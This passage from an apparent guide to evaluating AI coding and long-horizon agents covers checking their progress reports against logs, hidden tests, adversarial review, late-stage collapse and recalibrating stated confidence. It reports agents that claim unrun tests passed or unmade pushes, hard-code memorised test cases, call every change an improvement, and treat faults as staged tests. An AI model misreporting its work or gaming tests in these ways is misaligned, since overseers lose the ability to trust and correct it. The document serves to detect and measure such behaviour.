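3. Flag the statement if the log contradicts it, or if it asserts a check that never took place.
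4. Remove the flag only if the same message discloses that specific gap. "Let me know if you hit issues" does not cover a test suite that the agent never ran.

Some false claims are easy to find this way. In one session examined by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the agent reported "All tests pass", but its commands had only searched the text of the test files. In another, the agent claimed to have pushed its changes, but the log contained no push.

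In other cases, the agent cites real evidence that applies to something else. Yang, He and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it applied to an older version, and the new one had not started. A checker should ask which version the evidence applies to, where the work went and under what conditions the agent tested it. The checker should start with the claims that people will use to decide whether to merge or deploy the work.

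Checking only the claims in the report will miss anything it leaves out. The checker also has to list the errors, skipped items and workarounds using the log and the task's requirements, then look for each one in the report, which is slower. Zhang found lies of omission harder to detect than active misconduct because the judge had to check the whole transcript.

Direct questions can recover some of the missing information. In Xu and colleagues' study, agents correctly answered 93.6% of the questions about their own work when asked in a separate copy of the run. A supervisor could ask which commands failed, which requirements the agent never tested and which problems it worked around. The supervisor still needs to check the answers against the log, because the models that had claimed completion too early in StageIF repeated the claim when asked again.

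A model can do much of the comparison, but its verdicts need testing first. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge claims that simple text matching could not classify. In a sample of 99 claims, the model found support in the log for 67%, while a human found support for 36%. They disagreed on 44 claims, and in 37 of those only the model found support.

Yang, He and colleagues had better results with FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and a guide to common reporting errors. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. With only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. In one case, FaithDetector flagged that a list described as having "infinite scroll" had a "Load more" button, which the simpler prompt missed. The guide may explain the improvement, but the two methods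 also differed in other instructions, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. The comparison also doesn't show that FaithDetector would be equally accurate outside SWE-chat.

### Running tests the agent did not choose

A log can show that the agent ran a test, but not that the test was adequate. One agent in the study by Yang, He and colleagues tested a rebuilt plugin with a simulated client, but not with the program's real services. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should start normally. When the user tried it, the plugin hung.

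Agents can also fit their work to the tests they can see. SpecBench, a benchmark by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, has 30 programming tasks ranging from data parsers to operating-system kernels. According to The Brief's *Do coding agents actually work or just trick the tests?* (2026), every frontier model passed nearly all the visible tests but systematically failed hidden tests that simulated real use. One submission was a 2,900-line table of memorised test cases.

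The person checking the work should keep some tests hidden from the agent and run them on a clean copy of the exact version it delivered. These tests should also cover the conditions the agent claims to have handled. One agent had to restore a database's indexes in several situations and announced that all its tasks were complete after two index tests passed. Neither test covered tables that already had a certain type of key, and the agent's code skipped the indexes on those tables.

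### Asking a reviewer to find faults

When tests are missing or incomplete, a second copy of the model can review the result. Kaddour and colleagues call their request to look for bugs, described earlier, an adversarial review. The table compares it with an ordinary review.

| Measure | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
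| ECE, adversarial review | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Remaining overconfidence | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| Fall in estimates for working patches | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Fall in estimates for failed patches | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |

Calibration improved for all three models. For GPT, the adversarial review only lowered the scores. A correction fitted to the ordinary review's estimates did much better, with an ECE of 0.01. Gemini's and Claude's estimates both fell more for failed patches, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini).

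An adversarial review cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary one, and took 23 steps instead of 13. The extra 29 cents is probably worth paying for work that someone is about to deploy, provided the reviewer does more than give a lower score. Yang, He and colleagues found that once a user challenged a false report, resolving it took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time.

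The share of failed patches given at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%, but many bad patches still looked likely to work. For the failed login repair described earlier, the adversarial reviewer estimated an 85% chance of success, only slightly below the ordinary reviewer's 92%.

Agreement among reviewers is also an unsafe substitute for tests. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before any work began on whether the repair would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. In adversarial reviews of the finished patches, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of those shared predictions were right.

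A specific fault is more useful than a low score because someone can try to reproduce it. One repair to the Open Library website made a one-line change that added a field to a list. The ordinary reviewer found the change plausible and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The adversarial reviewer traced the code further, found that another function would still leave the field out of the response, and gave the change a 25% chance. A supervisor could confirm that fault with a single search request.

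## Designing evaluations that catch late-stage collapse

A check of the finished work can show that only five of ten requirements are met, but not whether the agent ever met more. The agent may have met nine by step 84 and then broken four of them with careless edits. A supervisor who noticed in time could have restored an earlier copy of the files.

In a *late-stage collapse*, verified progress rises to a peak, then either falls or stalls until the run ends, while the agent's reported progress holds steady or rises. The agent may still notice the problem and correct its report before the end. To measure how often that happens, evaluators should identify falls and stalls from verified progress alone, then check the reports. If they counted only the cases that agents failed to report, the reporting rate would always be zero.

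A run can also stall late because the hardest part of the task comes last. An agent that meets nine easy requirements, gets stuck on a difficult tenth and reports 90% hasn't become worse at anything, and its report is accurate. Or the run may have been doomed from early on. If the agent designs a database at step 10 that can't store what the last requirement needs, the mistake may not come to light until step 90. Evaluators can tell these cases apart by giving saved files from the run to a fresh agent:

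| What happened | Fresh agent starts from the files at the peak | Fresh agent starts from the files at step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Late-stage collapse | Usually succeeds | Usually succeeds |
| Hardest part comes last | Usually fails | Usually fails |
| Early mistake, discovered late | Usually fails | Usually succeeds |

The fresh agent should not see the old conversation. If this agent succeeds from the peak but copies that still have the conversation do not, the cause is probably something in the run's history, such as a false belief that the agent keeps rereading.

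### An agent that calls every change an improvement

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, recorded a collapse step by step. A frontier model edited the sign-up pages of a web app to attract more sign-ups, making one change in each of six cycles. After each change, a simulator that the agent could not reach counted the sign-ups from a fixed group of simulated users. In one run, the count started at 33:

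| Cycle | Change | Sign-ups afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removed two steps before sign-up | 47 | +14 |
| 2 | Rewrote the landing page with a clear headline and button | 95 | +48 |
| 3 | Removed a verification step | 104 | +9 |
| 4 | Added text about satisfied customers above the button | 98 | −6 |
| 5 | Put an email field on the landing page | 97 | −1 |
| 6 | Added a quotation from a named customer | 91 | −6 |

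The agent claimed that all six changes would raise sign-ups. An evaluation that stopped after three cycles would have found its reports completely accurate.

Across nine runs of this task, 56% of the 54 changes failed to raise sign-ups, although the agent claimed an improvement every time. The results depended on who decided whether to keep each change. In three runs, the agent's own claim was enough. Average sign-ups peaked at 95.0 and ended at 76.7, a loss of 19%, and sign-ups fell after their peak in all three runs. In three others, a stronger model read the files and the changes before deciding. It still accepted 40% of the unhelpful changes and rejected 38% of the helpful ones, and average sign-ups fell from a peak of 100.0 to 86.7. In the last three, the simulator decided and the average reached 113.0. Sign-ups could not fall in those runs because the rule rejected every change that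 didn't raise them.

This small pilot tested one unnamed model and required a new change in every cycle. An agent that was free to stop after its best ideas might have kept its peak. The measure of progress was also flawed because the simulator rewarded the agent for removing email verification. That change could simply let in more unverified users, so some of the rise to 104 may not have been a useful improvement.

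The stronger model made no errors on a second task, which had five requirements that anyone could check in the files. The agent's own claims were no more accurate there, and half of the changes accepted on its word achieved nothing. So an independent reader can catch a false report when the evidence is in the files, but not when it depends on how customers respond.

Park and Choi began the project after seeing the stalled form of collapse in a real web service. Over six weeks and 61 cycles, the system accepted every cycle for which it relied on the agent's own verdict, while the service's results stagnated. Their July 2026 measurements used a frontier model, so this failure is recent, but testing one model can't show how common it is.

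### A simulated year with a vending machine

The best-known breakdowns in long runs come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which an agent operates a simulated vending machine. Each model had five runs, each with $500 and up to 2,000 messages to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. Sales stopped on average 82.2% of the way through the run for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 80.3% for o3-mini, the two best models.

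Those averages can't establish that a typical run collapsed about four fifths of the way through. Four runs that sold to the end and one that stopped after 11% would also average 82.2%. Sonnet's shortest run did go wrong early. The agent assumed that an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, although deliveries could arrive later in the day. When it could not restock the machine, it declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. The run lasted about 18 simulated days, and most of its 1,076 messages came after the agent declared the business closed.

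In o3-mini's worst run, the agent made the same mistake about a delivery and later stopped calling its tools correctly. For about 1,300 messages, it wrote that it was advancing to the next day without doing so. This is a clear case of false reporting during a stall, but it began less than halfway through the run.

A late report can also be too pessimistic. After 1,729 messages, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money. Evaluators should let stalled runs continue, because some recover. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it worked out from the date of an email that its stock had arrived, and it began selling again.

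Backlund and Petersson found little sign that collapse comes when an agent's memory fills up, so evaluators probably can't use that point to decide where to look. Sonnet's memory was full after 51 days on average, but its sales stopped after 102. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17.

The best current models seem to have largely overcome these breakdowns. The successor benchmark, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The company reports that the top models tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the three newer models averaged between $9,235 and $14,428. Some of the improvement may come from the harness, which now has better tools for notes and reminders.

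These scores are weaker evidence about whether the agents' reports stay accurate. Both versions score the agent's money, not what it says about its progress, and Andon Labs remarks that models "misremember prices all the time". A final balance also doesn't show how the agent reached it. An agent that earned steadily to $9,000 scores the same as one that reached $12,000 and lost a quarter of it. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of vending operations, makes the general point that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and also examines how performance changes over time.

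A steady year also doesn't mean that the business did well. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times Astra's balance.

### Telling a late collapse from a steady failure rate

Some runs will fail near the end even if the agent is as reliable then as it was at the start. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs by nine models and found that success falls geometrically as tasks get longer. A constant chance of failure at each step produces this pattern. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from an error completes a reassuring 85% of 8-step tasks, but only 52% of 32-step tasks and 13% of 100-step tasks.

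To find a collapse specific to the end of a run, evaluators need the failure rate among runs that have not yet failed. The table shows 1,000 hypothetical runs, each with a 1% chance of failing at every step.

| Steps | Intact at the start | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 1,000 | 182 | 18% |
| 21–40 | 818 | 149 | 18% |
| 41–60 | 669 | 122 | 18% |
| 61–80 | 547 | 100 | 18% |
| 81–100 | 447 | 81 | 18% |

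The last fifth has the fewest failures only because fewer runs are left to fail. If 200 of the 447 remaining runs had failed in that fifth, the failure rate would be 45%, which would mean something had changed late in the run.

Test runs must be long enough to reach the collapse. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) treats an agent's breaking point as a region in which success drops sharply and recoverable errors give way to ones that derail the run. Where that region falls depends on the model and the kind of work, so no standard length will do. A sensible pilot doubles the task length until failures become common, and the main evaluation then covers lengths on both sides of that point.

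Longer tasks are often harder as well, which makes it difficult to tell whether length caused a failure. Evaluators can separate the two by building tasks from interchangeable parts, such as 20, 40, 80 or 160 customer records that each need the same kind of correction. They should shuffle the records so that the same record comes early in some runs and late in others. If the agent corrects a record 95% of the time when it comes fifth and 70% of the time when it comes 150th, the record's difficulty can't explain the drop.

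### What checkpoints at 25%, 50% and 75% miss

Three evenly spaced checkpoints leave the last quarter of the run unobserved. A collapse at 90% comes after all of them, so the reports and the verified state may agree each time. Consider an invented run of 100 steps with ten equally weighted requirements:

| Step | Verified progress | Reported progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
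| 50 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 80 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 84 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 88 | 60% | 90% | +30 points |
| 92 | 50% | 90% | +40 points |
| 96 | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| 100 | 50% | 80% | +30 points |

Between steps 84 and 88, an edit to a shared file breaks three requirements, and a later edit breaks a fourth. At step 96 the agent discovers one of the four and lowers its report, but it never finds the other three. Four measures describe the collapse:

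| Measure | Definition | In this run |
|---|---|---|
| Peak-to-final loss | Highest verified progress minus final verified progress | 90 − 50 = 40 points |
| Onset step | First checkpoint after which verified progress stays below its peak; for a stall, the checkpoint of the last gain | Step 88 |
| Reporting delay | Steps from onset until the agent first reports that it has lost a requirement or is stuck | 96 − 88 = 8 steps |
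| Final gap | Final reported progress minus final verified progress | 80 − 50 = 30 points |

An evaluator with only the three early checkpoints would conclude that this agent reports its progress perfectly. Adding a check at the end would reveal the final gap of 30 points, but the loss would appear to be 20 points instead of 40, because the highest earlier reading was 70%. The loss could have started at any point after step 75, and the evaluator couldn't calculate the reporting delay.

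The last fifth of a run needs checkpoints close together. A 100-step run, for example, could have one every ten steps up to step 80 and every two steps after that, for a total of 18. A checkpoint at 90% can't replace one at the end, because the confidence of Li and colleagues' search agents became a good guide to failure only at the last step.

The length of a live run isn't known in advance, so the harness should save the files and the conversation after every step. When the run ends, the evaluator chooses the checkpoints, tests the files saved at each one, and asks a copy of the agent the progress question, showing it only the conversation up to that checkpoint. The evaluator can also use the saved files from steps 85 to 87 to find the edit that caused the damage.

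Data on reporting delay should include agents that never report the loss. In the example, an agent that kept reporting 90% should be recorded as "no report within 12 steps". Leaving out such cases would shorten the average delay by removing the worst ones.

Measurement noise can create an apparent loss because the peak is the reading most likely to be inflated by noise. Suppose true progress is constant and each of 20 readings has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest reading will then exceed the last one by 5.6 points on average. Park and Choi avoided this problem by using the same simulated users throughout a run. Where that isn't possible, as with daily sales, evaluators should set a minimum loss in advance that is well above what noise alone would produce.

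### Warning signs in the agent's actions

Even when a task has no list of requirements to check at each step, an agent's behaviour may still show when a run breaks down. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) looks for a "meltdown", in which an agent goes from coherent but mistaken work to loops, contradictions and invented tool results. It detects the onset from the entropy, or variety, of the tool calls in a sliding window. Ten calls spread evenly over five tools have an entropy of 2.3 bits, while ten calls to the same tool have an entropy of zero.

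*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists simpler rules for spotting an agent that is stuck. A harness can check whether the same action and result already occurred in the last few steps, or whether consecutive actions are nearly identical. It can also flag the agent as stalled when a measure of progress, such as the number of passing tests, hasn't improved for a set number of steps.

Rules about repetition would probably have missed the collapse in the sign-up task, because the agent made a new and sensible-looking change each time. The rule about progress would have caught it, but only with the simulator's count, since the agent reported an improvement every cycle. Entropy couldn't be measured once o3-mini typed out its tool calls instead of making them. These signals are useful for deciding which runs to inspect, but the onset step should be based on verified progress wherever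 possible.

### Causing the same fault early and late

Natural collapses are hard to compare because each has its own cause. An evaluator can instead break the same thing at two points and see whether the agent is slower to notice the later fault:

1. Choose a requirement that the agent meets early, such as a working login page.
2. Run the task in three versions. Break the login page at step 20 in one, break it in the same way at step 85 in another, and leave it alone in the third.
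3. After each fault, give the agent the same number of steps to notice, such as 15, and ask for its progress at the same intervals.
4. Compare how often the agent reports the broken login page within those 15 steps.

The equal time limit matters because an agent has 80 steps left after the early fault and only 15 after the late one. If the evaluator compared the final results, the agent would seem less attentive late in the run even if it noticed both faults equally quickly. The unbroken version shows how often the agent reports a fault that isn't there and whether it tends to break the login page on its own.

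The disruptions in Yang and colleagues' simulated homes can't be used for this comparison. They occurred whenever an action happened to be eligible, so the early and late faults were of different kinds and affected different tasks.

An agent may also recognise that a fault is part of a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the benchmark's paper while running Vending-Bench 2, assumed a supplier's closure was staged, and treated customer complaints as test questions. The model also placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it ranked 12th.

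An agent that expects sabotage may check its work more often than it would in ordinary work, which would inflate its reporting rate. To reduce suspicion, the faults should resemble everyday events, such as another program restoring an old settings file, and many runs should contain no faults. Evaluators can also search the agent's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, then publish results with and without the runs where those signs appear.

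### Keeping the runs that time out

Evaluators sometimes drop runs that reach the time limit, on the grounds that they never finished. But stalled runs are especially likely to reach the limit, so this removes many of the failures the evaluation is meant to find.

If 20 of 100 runs time out and 10 of the 100 collapse, including 8 that timed out, the true collapse rate is 10%. Excluding the runs that timed out makes it appear to be 2.5% (2 of 80). The o3-mini run with 1,300 messages of imaginary tool calls continued until the simulation ended, so excluding runs that timed out would have removed one of the clearest failures in the study.

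When a run reaches the limit or ends early, the harness should record the verified state and request a final report from the agent. Vending-Bench 2, for example, ends a run if the agent can't pay its daily fee for more than ten days in a row. If the average balance for later days left out these runs, the remaining businesses would seem to improve. Finished runs distort average forecasts in the same way. Evaluators should discard a run only when the test equipment fails, as in a server crash, and should publish how many runs they discarded.

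### How many runs an evaluation needs

Collapses are probably uncommon in strong agents, which makes it hard to measure how well the agents report them. If 10 of 100 runs collapse, the 95% confidence interval for the collapse rate is about 6% to 17%, which may be precise enough for many purposes. But if the agent reports five of those ten collapses before the end, the interval for the reporting rate is much wider, about 24% to 76%.

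The precision of the estimated reporting rate depends on how many runs collapse. Narrowing its confidence interval to about 10 points on either side takes roughly 96 collapses, or 960 runs if one in ten collapses. Andon Labs puts the cost of one simulated year at $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so 960 runs of that length would cost about $100,000 with Sol and $780,000 with Astra.

Published results are usually based on far fewer runs. With five runs, as in the original Vending-Bench, an agent that collapses 10% of the time has a 59% chance of showing no collapse. Even if none of the five runs collapses, the true collapse rate could be as high as 45% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). The steady performance of the top models on Vending-Bench 2 is therefore good evidence that they don't usually collapse, but weak evidence that collapse is rare for any one of them.

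Averaging across runs makes rare collapses even harder to see. If one run in ten loses 40 points at the end, average verified progress falls by only 4 points. Evaluators should therefore publish the loss, onset, delay and final gap for every run, along with the averages.

Testing with injected faults takes far fewer runs, because every run with a fault gives the agent something to report. If an agent notices 80% of early faults and 50% of late ones, 39 independent runs of each kind would be enough to detect the difference with the usual 80% power. At GPT-6 Sol's price for a simulated year, those 78 runs would cost about $8,100. Runs with injected faults can't show how often work collapses without interference, so it makes sense to estimate that rate from ordinary runs and use injected faults to measure how well the agent reports the damage.

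## Correcting reports with a model's track record

An agent that succeeds in only 40% of the runs where it reports 90% confidence can still be useful to a supervisor who knows that success rate. *Recalibration* uses a model's past reports and their outcomes to replace each new stated probability with a more realistic one. It doesn't require retraining the model or changing its prompt, and a program can apply it as soon as a report arrives.

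### Fitting a correction on past runs

The procedure has four steps:

1. Add the type of task to the checkpoint log described earlier, which already holds each report, its stage, the model and harness versions, and the outcome.
2. Put the tasks in date order and set the most recent ones aside, keeping all runs of a task together.
3. Fit a correction on the earlier tasks, using one model's answers to the same question at the same stage.
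4. Freeze the correction, apply it once to the later tasks, and compare the corrected probabilities with what happened.

Testing the correction on later tasks is essential because anyone can fit a correction to outcomes they already know. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of models that analyse code, similarly fits each correction on one set of predictions and applies it once to a test set used for nothing else. Splitting the tasks by date also tests whether the correction still works when the tasks change.

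The usual correction is

corrected probability = σ(a × logit(q) + b)

where q is the stated probability, logit(q) = ln(q / (1 − q)) is the natural logarithm of its odds, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability. The formula is easier to follow in odds:

corrected odds = e^b × (stated odds)^a

Suppose a = 0.5 and b = −1.5. A stated 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The square root of 9 is 3, and multiplying by e^(−1.5), or 0.22, gives odds of 0.67 to 1, a probability of 40%. A stated 70% means odds of 2.33 to 1. The square root of 2.33 is 1.53, and the same multiplication gives odds of 0.34 to 1, a probability of 25%.

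The number b moves all the forecasts up or down, while a sets how much the differences between them count. The forecasts stay the same when a = 1 and b = 0, and every report gets the same corrected probability when a = 0. This formula always gives a result between 0% and 100%, whereas subtracting 20 points from every forecast, as in the first example of ten runs, would turn a stated 10% into −10%.

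Reports of exactly 100% have infinite odds, so the evaluator has to cap them before fitting. The choice of cap can matter a great deal, since in the example 99% is corrected to 69% but 99.9% is corrected to 88%. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before the run averaged 99% in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, so the cap would affect many of its reports.

Software finds a and b by choosing the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable, a method called Platt scaling. The table shows an invented record of 400 past reports that gives the values above, with results from 400 later runs on new tasks.

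| Stated probability | Past successes | Corrected probability | Later successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 of 100 | 18% | 22 of 100 |
| 70% | 25 of 100 | 25% | 24 of 100 |
| 90% | 40 of 100 | 40% | 43 of 100 |
| 99% | 69 of 100 | 69% | 63 of 100 |

On the later runs, the stated probabilities are too high by 39 points on average, while the corrected ones are off by 3.5 points. Correction lowers the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21. An evaluator should also score a constant forecast equal to the past success rate, which here is 38% and gives a Brier score of 0.24. If the corrected probabilities don't score better than the constant forecast, the agent's reports add no predictive information beyond the past success rate.

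Other corrections assume less about how confidence relates to success. *Histogram binning* replaces each confidence with the success rate of past reports in the same bin. *Isotonic regression* fits a series of steps that never goes down. Both can fit noise in a small record. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) requires at least ten items in each histogram bin and warns that isotonic regression has no such protection. *Beyond Confidence* notes that Platt scaling may extrapolate poorly when accuracy doesn't rise steadily with confidence. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), switching between the three methods changed ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03. Records of agents' runs are usually short, so Platt scaling, which fits only two numbers, seems a sensible default.

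### A separate correction for each stage

If bias drifts during a run, the same stated probability corresponds to different chances of success at different checkpoints. The forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected from copies of Claude Opus 4.5 show how large the difference can be. The calculation below keeps a at 1 and, as a simplification, chooses b at each stage to convert the average forecast to the actual success rate of 27%.

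| Stage | Mean forecast | b | Corrected value of a stated 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 64% | −1.57 | 24% |
| 25% of steps | 58% | −1.32 | 29% |
| 50% of steps | 37% | −0.46 | 49% |
| 75% of steps | 17% | +0.59 | 73% |
| Finished patch | 61% | −1.44 | 26% |

The correction has to raise forecasts made at the 75% checkpoint and lower those made at every other point. An operator who applied the pre-run correction at the 75% checkpoint would lower the average forecast from 17% to 4%, even though 27% of the repairs worked.

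Fitting each stage separately requires less data than it seems to. Each run supplies a report at every checkpoint, so 100 runs give 100 reports for each stage. But splitting the record by model and task type leaves fewer runs for each fit. With two models and three types of task, 600 evenly divided runs leave 100 for each combination.

The stages for live runs have to be fixed numbers of steps or shares of the time limit, because a live run's final length isn't known yet.

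### Results from the household robots

Yang and colleagues applied the formula to all confidence scores in EmbodiedMonitor. They fitted a separate correction for each model and type of report, and required a to be zero or higher so that the correction could never reverse the ranking. They fitted the corrections on four fifths of the tasks, tested them on the remaining fifth, and rotated until every task had been used for testing. They averaged the results over three ways of dividing the tasks.

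The ECE fell for every model and every type of report. Each cell below gives it before and after correction, as a percentage.

| Model | Forecast before the run | Forecast during the run | Completed work | Review after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.3 → 7.6 | 34.8 → 5.6 | 16.2 → 7.4 | 27.0 → 9.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 14.4 → 8.3 | 9.2 → 5.0 | 4.6 → 4.1 | 13.7 → 11.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 34.5 → 8.5 | 27.1 → 4.7 | 7.0 → 4.4 | 19.0 → 12.0 |
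| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26.1 → 12.9 | 15.4 → 5.6 | 8.8 → 6.5 | 9.2 → 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.6 → 8.6 | 18.7 → 8.1 | 11.6 → 9.3 | 13.0 → 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49.2 → 7.3 | 44.5 → 7.4 | 16.0 → 3.7 | 33.1 → 9.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55.2 → 13.4 | 43.5 → 8.4 | 22.8 → 6.5 | 35.4 → 13.9 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 40.1 → 10.1 | 33.0 → 4.0 | 9.0 → 6.5 | 22.1 → 12.5 |

Correction reduced the largest errors the most. For forecasts made during the run, Gemini's error fell from 44.5% to 7.4%. Terra's error on these forecasts was by far the lowest before correction, but MiMo's was lower than Terra's afterwards. A badly overconfident model can therefore be as easy to correct as a mildly overconfident one, if its bias is consistent.

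The correction barely changed the expected calibration error (ECE) of Haiku's reviews of its finished work, from 9.22% to 9.17%. These reviews had little systematic bias to remove, and some of the remaining error may be chance. Each model wrote one review per task for 100 tasks. With 100 reports spread evenly over confidences of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, even a perfectly calibrated agent would show an ECE of about 7% by chance.

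The formula changes only the confidence attached to the lists of requirements. If Gemini lists all the requirements with 95% confidence and the correction lowers this to 45%, the supervisor learns that the list is probably wrong, but not which requirement the robot will miss. The test tasks came from the same set of 100 as the others, so the results don't show whether the corrections would work on later or different tasks.

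Correction gave its best result in the study on Gemini's reports of whether its last action had made progress, cutting the ECE from 20.4% to 0.03%. This was also the least useful result, because all the corrected scores fell into a single bin and their average happened to match the share of reports that were correct. A supervisor could use the scores to judge how reliable Gemini was in general, but they gave almost no indication of which reports to check. Gemini's original confidence had also given little indication of this, with a within-run AUROC of 0.50.

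Terra's corrected scores for the same kind of report had a higher ECE (2.3%), but its original confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 within runs. A supervisor who can check only a few reports would do much better with Terra's scores.

### An error of 0.01

Kaddour and colleagues corrected GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews with Platt scaling and reached an expected calibration error of 0.01, which is similarly impressive. They report this result only for GPT.

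Their paper describes no separate test data, so they may have fitted and tested the correction on the same 100 tasks. The ECE of 0.01 is consistent with this, because Platt scaling makes the average corrected probability equal the success rate of the tasks used for fitting. If they had fitted on 50 tasks and tested on the other 50, the success rates of the two halves would have differed by about 8 points on average by chance, and the ECE can't be smaller than the error in the average. Rotating the test tasks, as Yang and colleagues did, could also have produced an ECE of 0.01, because errors in opposite directions cancel when the results are combined.

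The ranking stayed weak under every correction method (an AUROC of 0.58). Ignoring the reviewer and giving every patch a 35% chance of success would have produced a Brier score of 0.23, better than GPT's ordinary review (0.40) or adversarial review (0.31). Always forecasting the success rate would also have beaten the best uncorrected methods for Gemini (0.17 against 0.51) and Claude (0.20 against 0.26). An operator would have to estimate the success rate from earlier tasks, but an error of a few percentage points would hardly change these comparisons.

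### New models with few runs

A newly released model has almost no track record, but similar models may have one. Suppose the older models in its family succeeded in 30% of the runs where they reported 90% at the halfway point. An operator could count this record as 20 runs with 6 successes. The new model then reports 90% in ten runs and succeeds in eight of them. Adding the two records gives

(6 + 8) / (20 + 10) = 47%

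The ten new runs alone would give 80%. In statistical terms, the older record is a *prior*, and its weight is the number of runs it counts as. The table shows that the weight has a large effect at first.

| Weight of the older record | Estimate after 8 successes in 10 | Estimate after 40 successes in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 2 runs | 72% | 78% |
| 8 runs | 58% | 73% |
| 20 runs | 47% | 66% |

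The operator should also check whether the new results fit the prior. If the prior weighted as 20 runs were right, eight or more successes in ten runs would happen less than 1% of the time. The new model therefore probably differs from its predecessors, and the 47% estimate is probably too low.

The best evidence on how heavily to weight the prior favours a small weight. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, predicted how often AI systems would succeed on benchmarks, using public results as the prior and up to 31 outcomes from the system itself. Across 79 combinations of system and benchmark, the average Brier score was 0.200 when the prior counted as much as two runs. It worsened to 0.209 with a weight of eight runs and 0.229 with 32. Weights below two runs were slightly worse than two.

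The public results made little difference. A prior that started every system at 50%, again with a weight of two runs, did very slightly better, though both scores round to 0.200. One reason may be that 46 of the 79 combinations had no usable record for the specific model, so the method used an average over all models. Ergun and colleagues also chose the weight after trying several on these data. They predicted success rates rather than correcting self-reports. For correcting self-reports, a family's shared overconfidence might be a more useful prior than its success rate.

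A correction borrowed from other models needs checking on each new model, because some models depart from the general pattern. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, examined a program that monitors coding runs and predicts their outcomes. Cao trained the program on some agents and applied it to others, using 4,989 runs by ten models. Its calibration generally did not vary widely between new agents, but two errors persisted through changes in the training agents, the tasks and the thresholds. The program was typically 14 points too confident when it predicted success for gpt-5-mini, and 11 points too confident when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6. The sizes of these errors may not apply to agents' own reports, because the predictions came from a separate program.

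An earlier version of the same model is the most natural source for a prior, as *Don't Pass@k* (2025) suggests for benchmark results. It can also supply a prior for the whole formula. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* pulls its fit gently towards a = 1 and b = 0, the values that leave confidence unchanged, so that a few odd outcomes can't produce an extreme correction. For a model from an overconfident family, it would make more sense to pull the fit towards the values that suited its predecessors.

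### Starting from the base rate

The planning fallacy in people's time estimates has a similar remedy. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who named the error, advised forecasters to consider the results of similar projects as well as the plan. In this method, which became known as *reference class forecasting*, the forecaster chooses a class of finished projects, finds out how they turned out, and starts from that record before considering what is special about the new one. Developers now give AI forecasters similar advice. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) instructs agents to establish the base rate first and anchor their initial estimate there.

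Pure reference class forecasting ignores the forecaster's confidence. If agents complete 35% of repairs like this one, the forecast is 35%, whether the agent reports 60% or 95%. The recalibration formula gives the same result when a = 0. When a is higher, the agent's report can move the forecast away from the base rate, and the track record determines how far. The two methods give nearly the same forecast for agents whose confidence doesn't distinguish good runs from bad, such as Gemini when it judged its last action.

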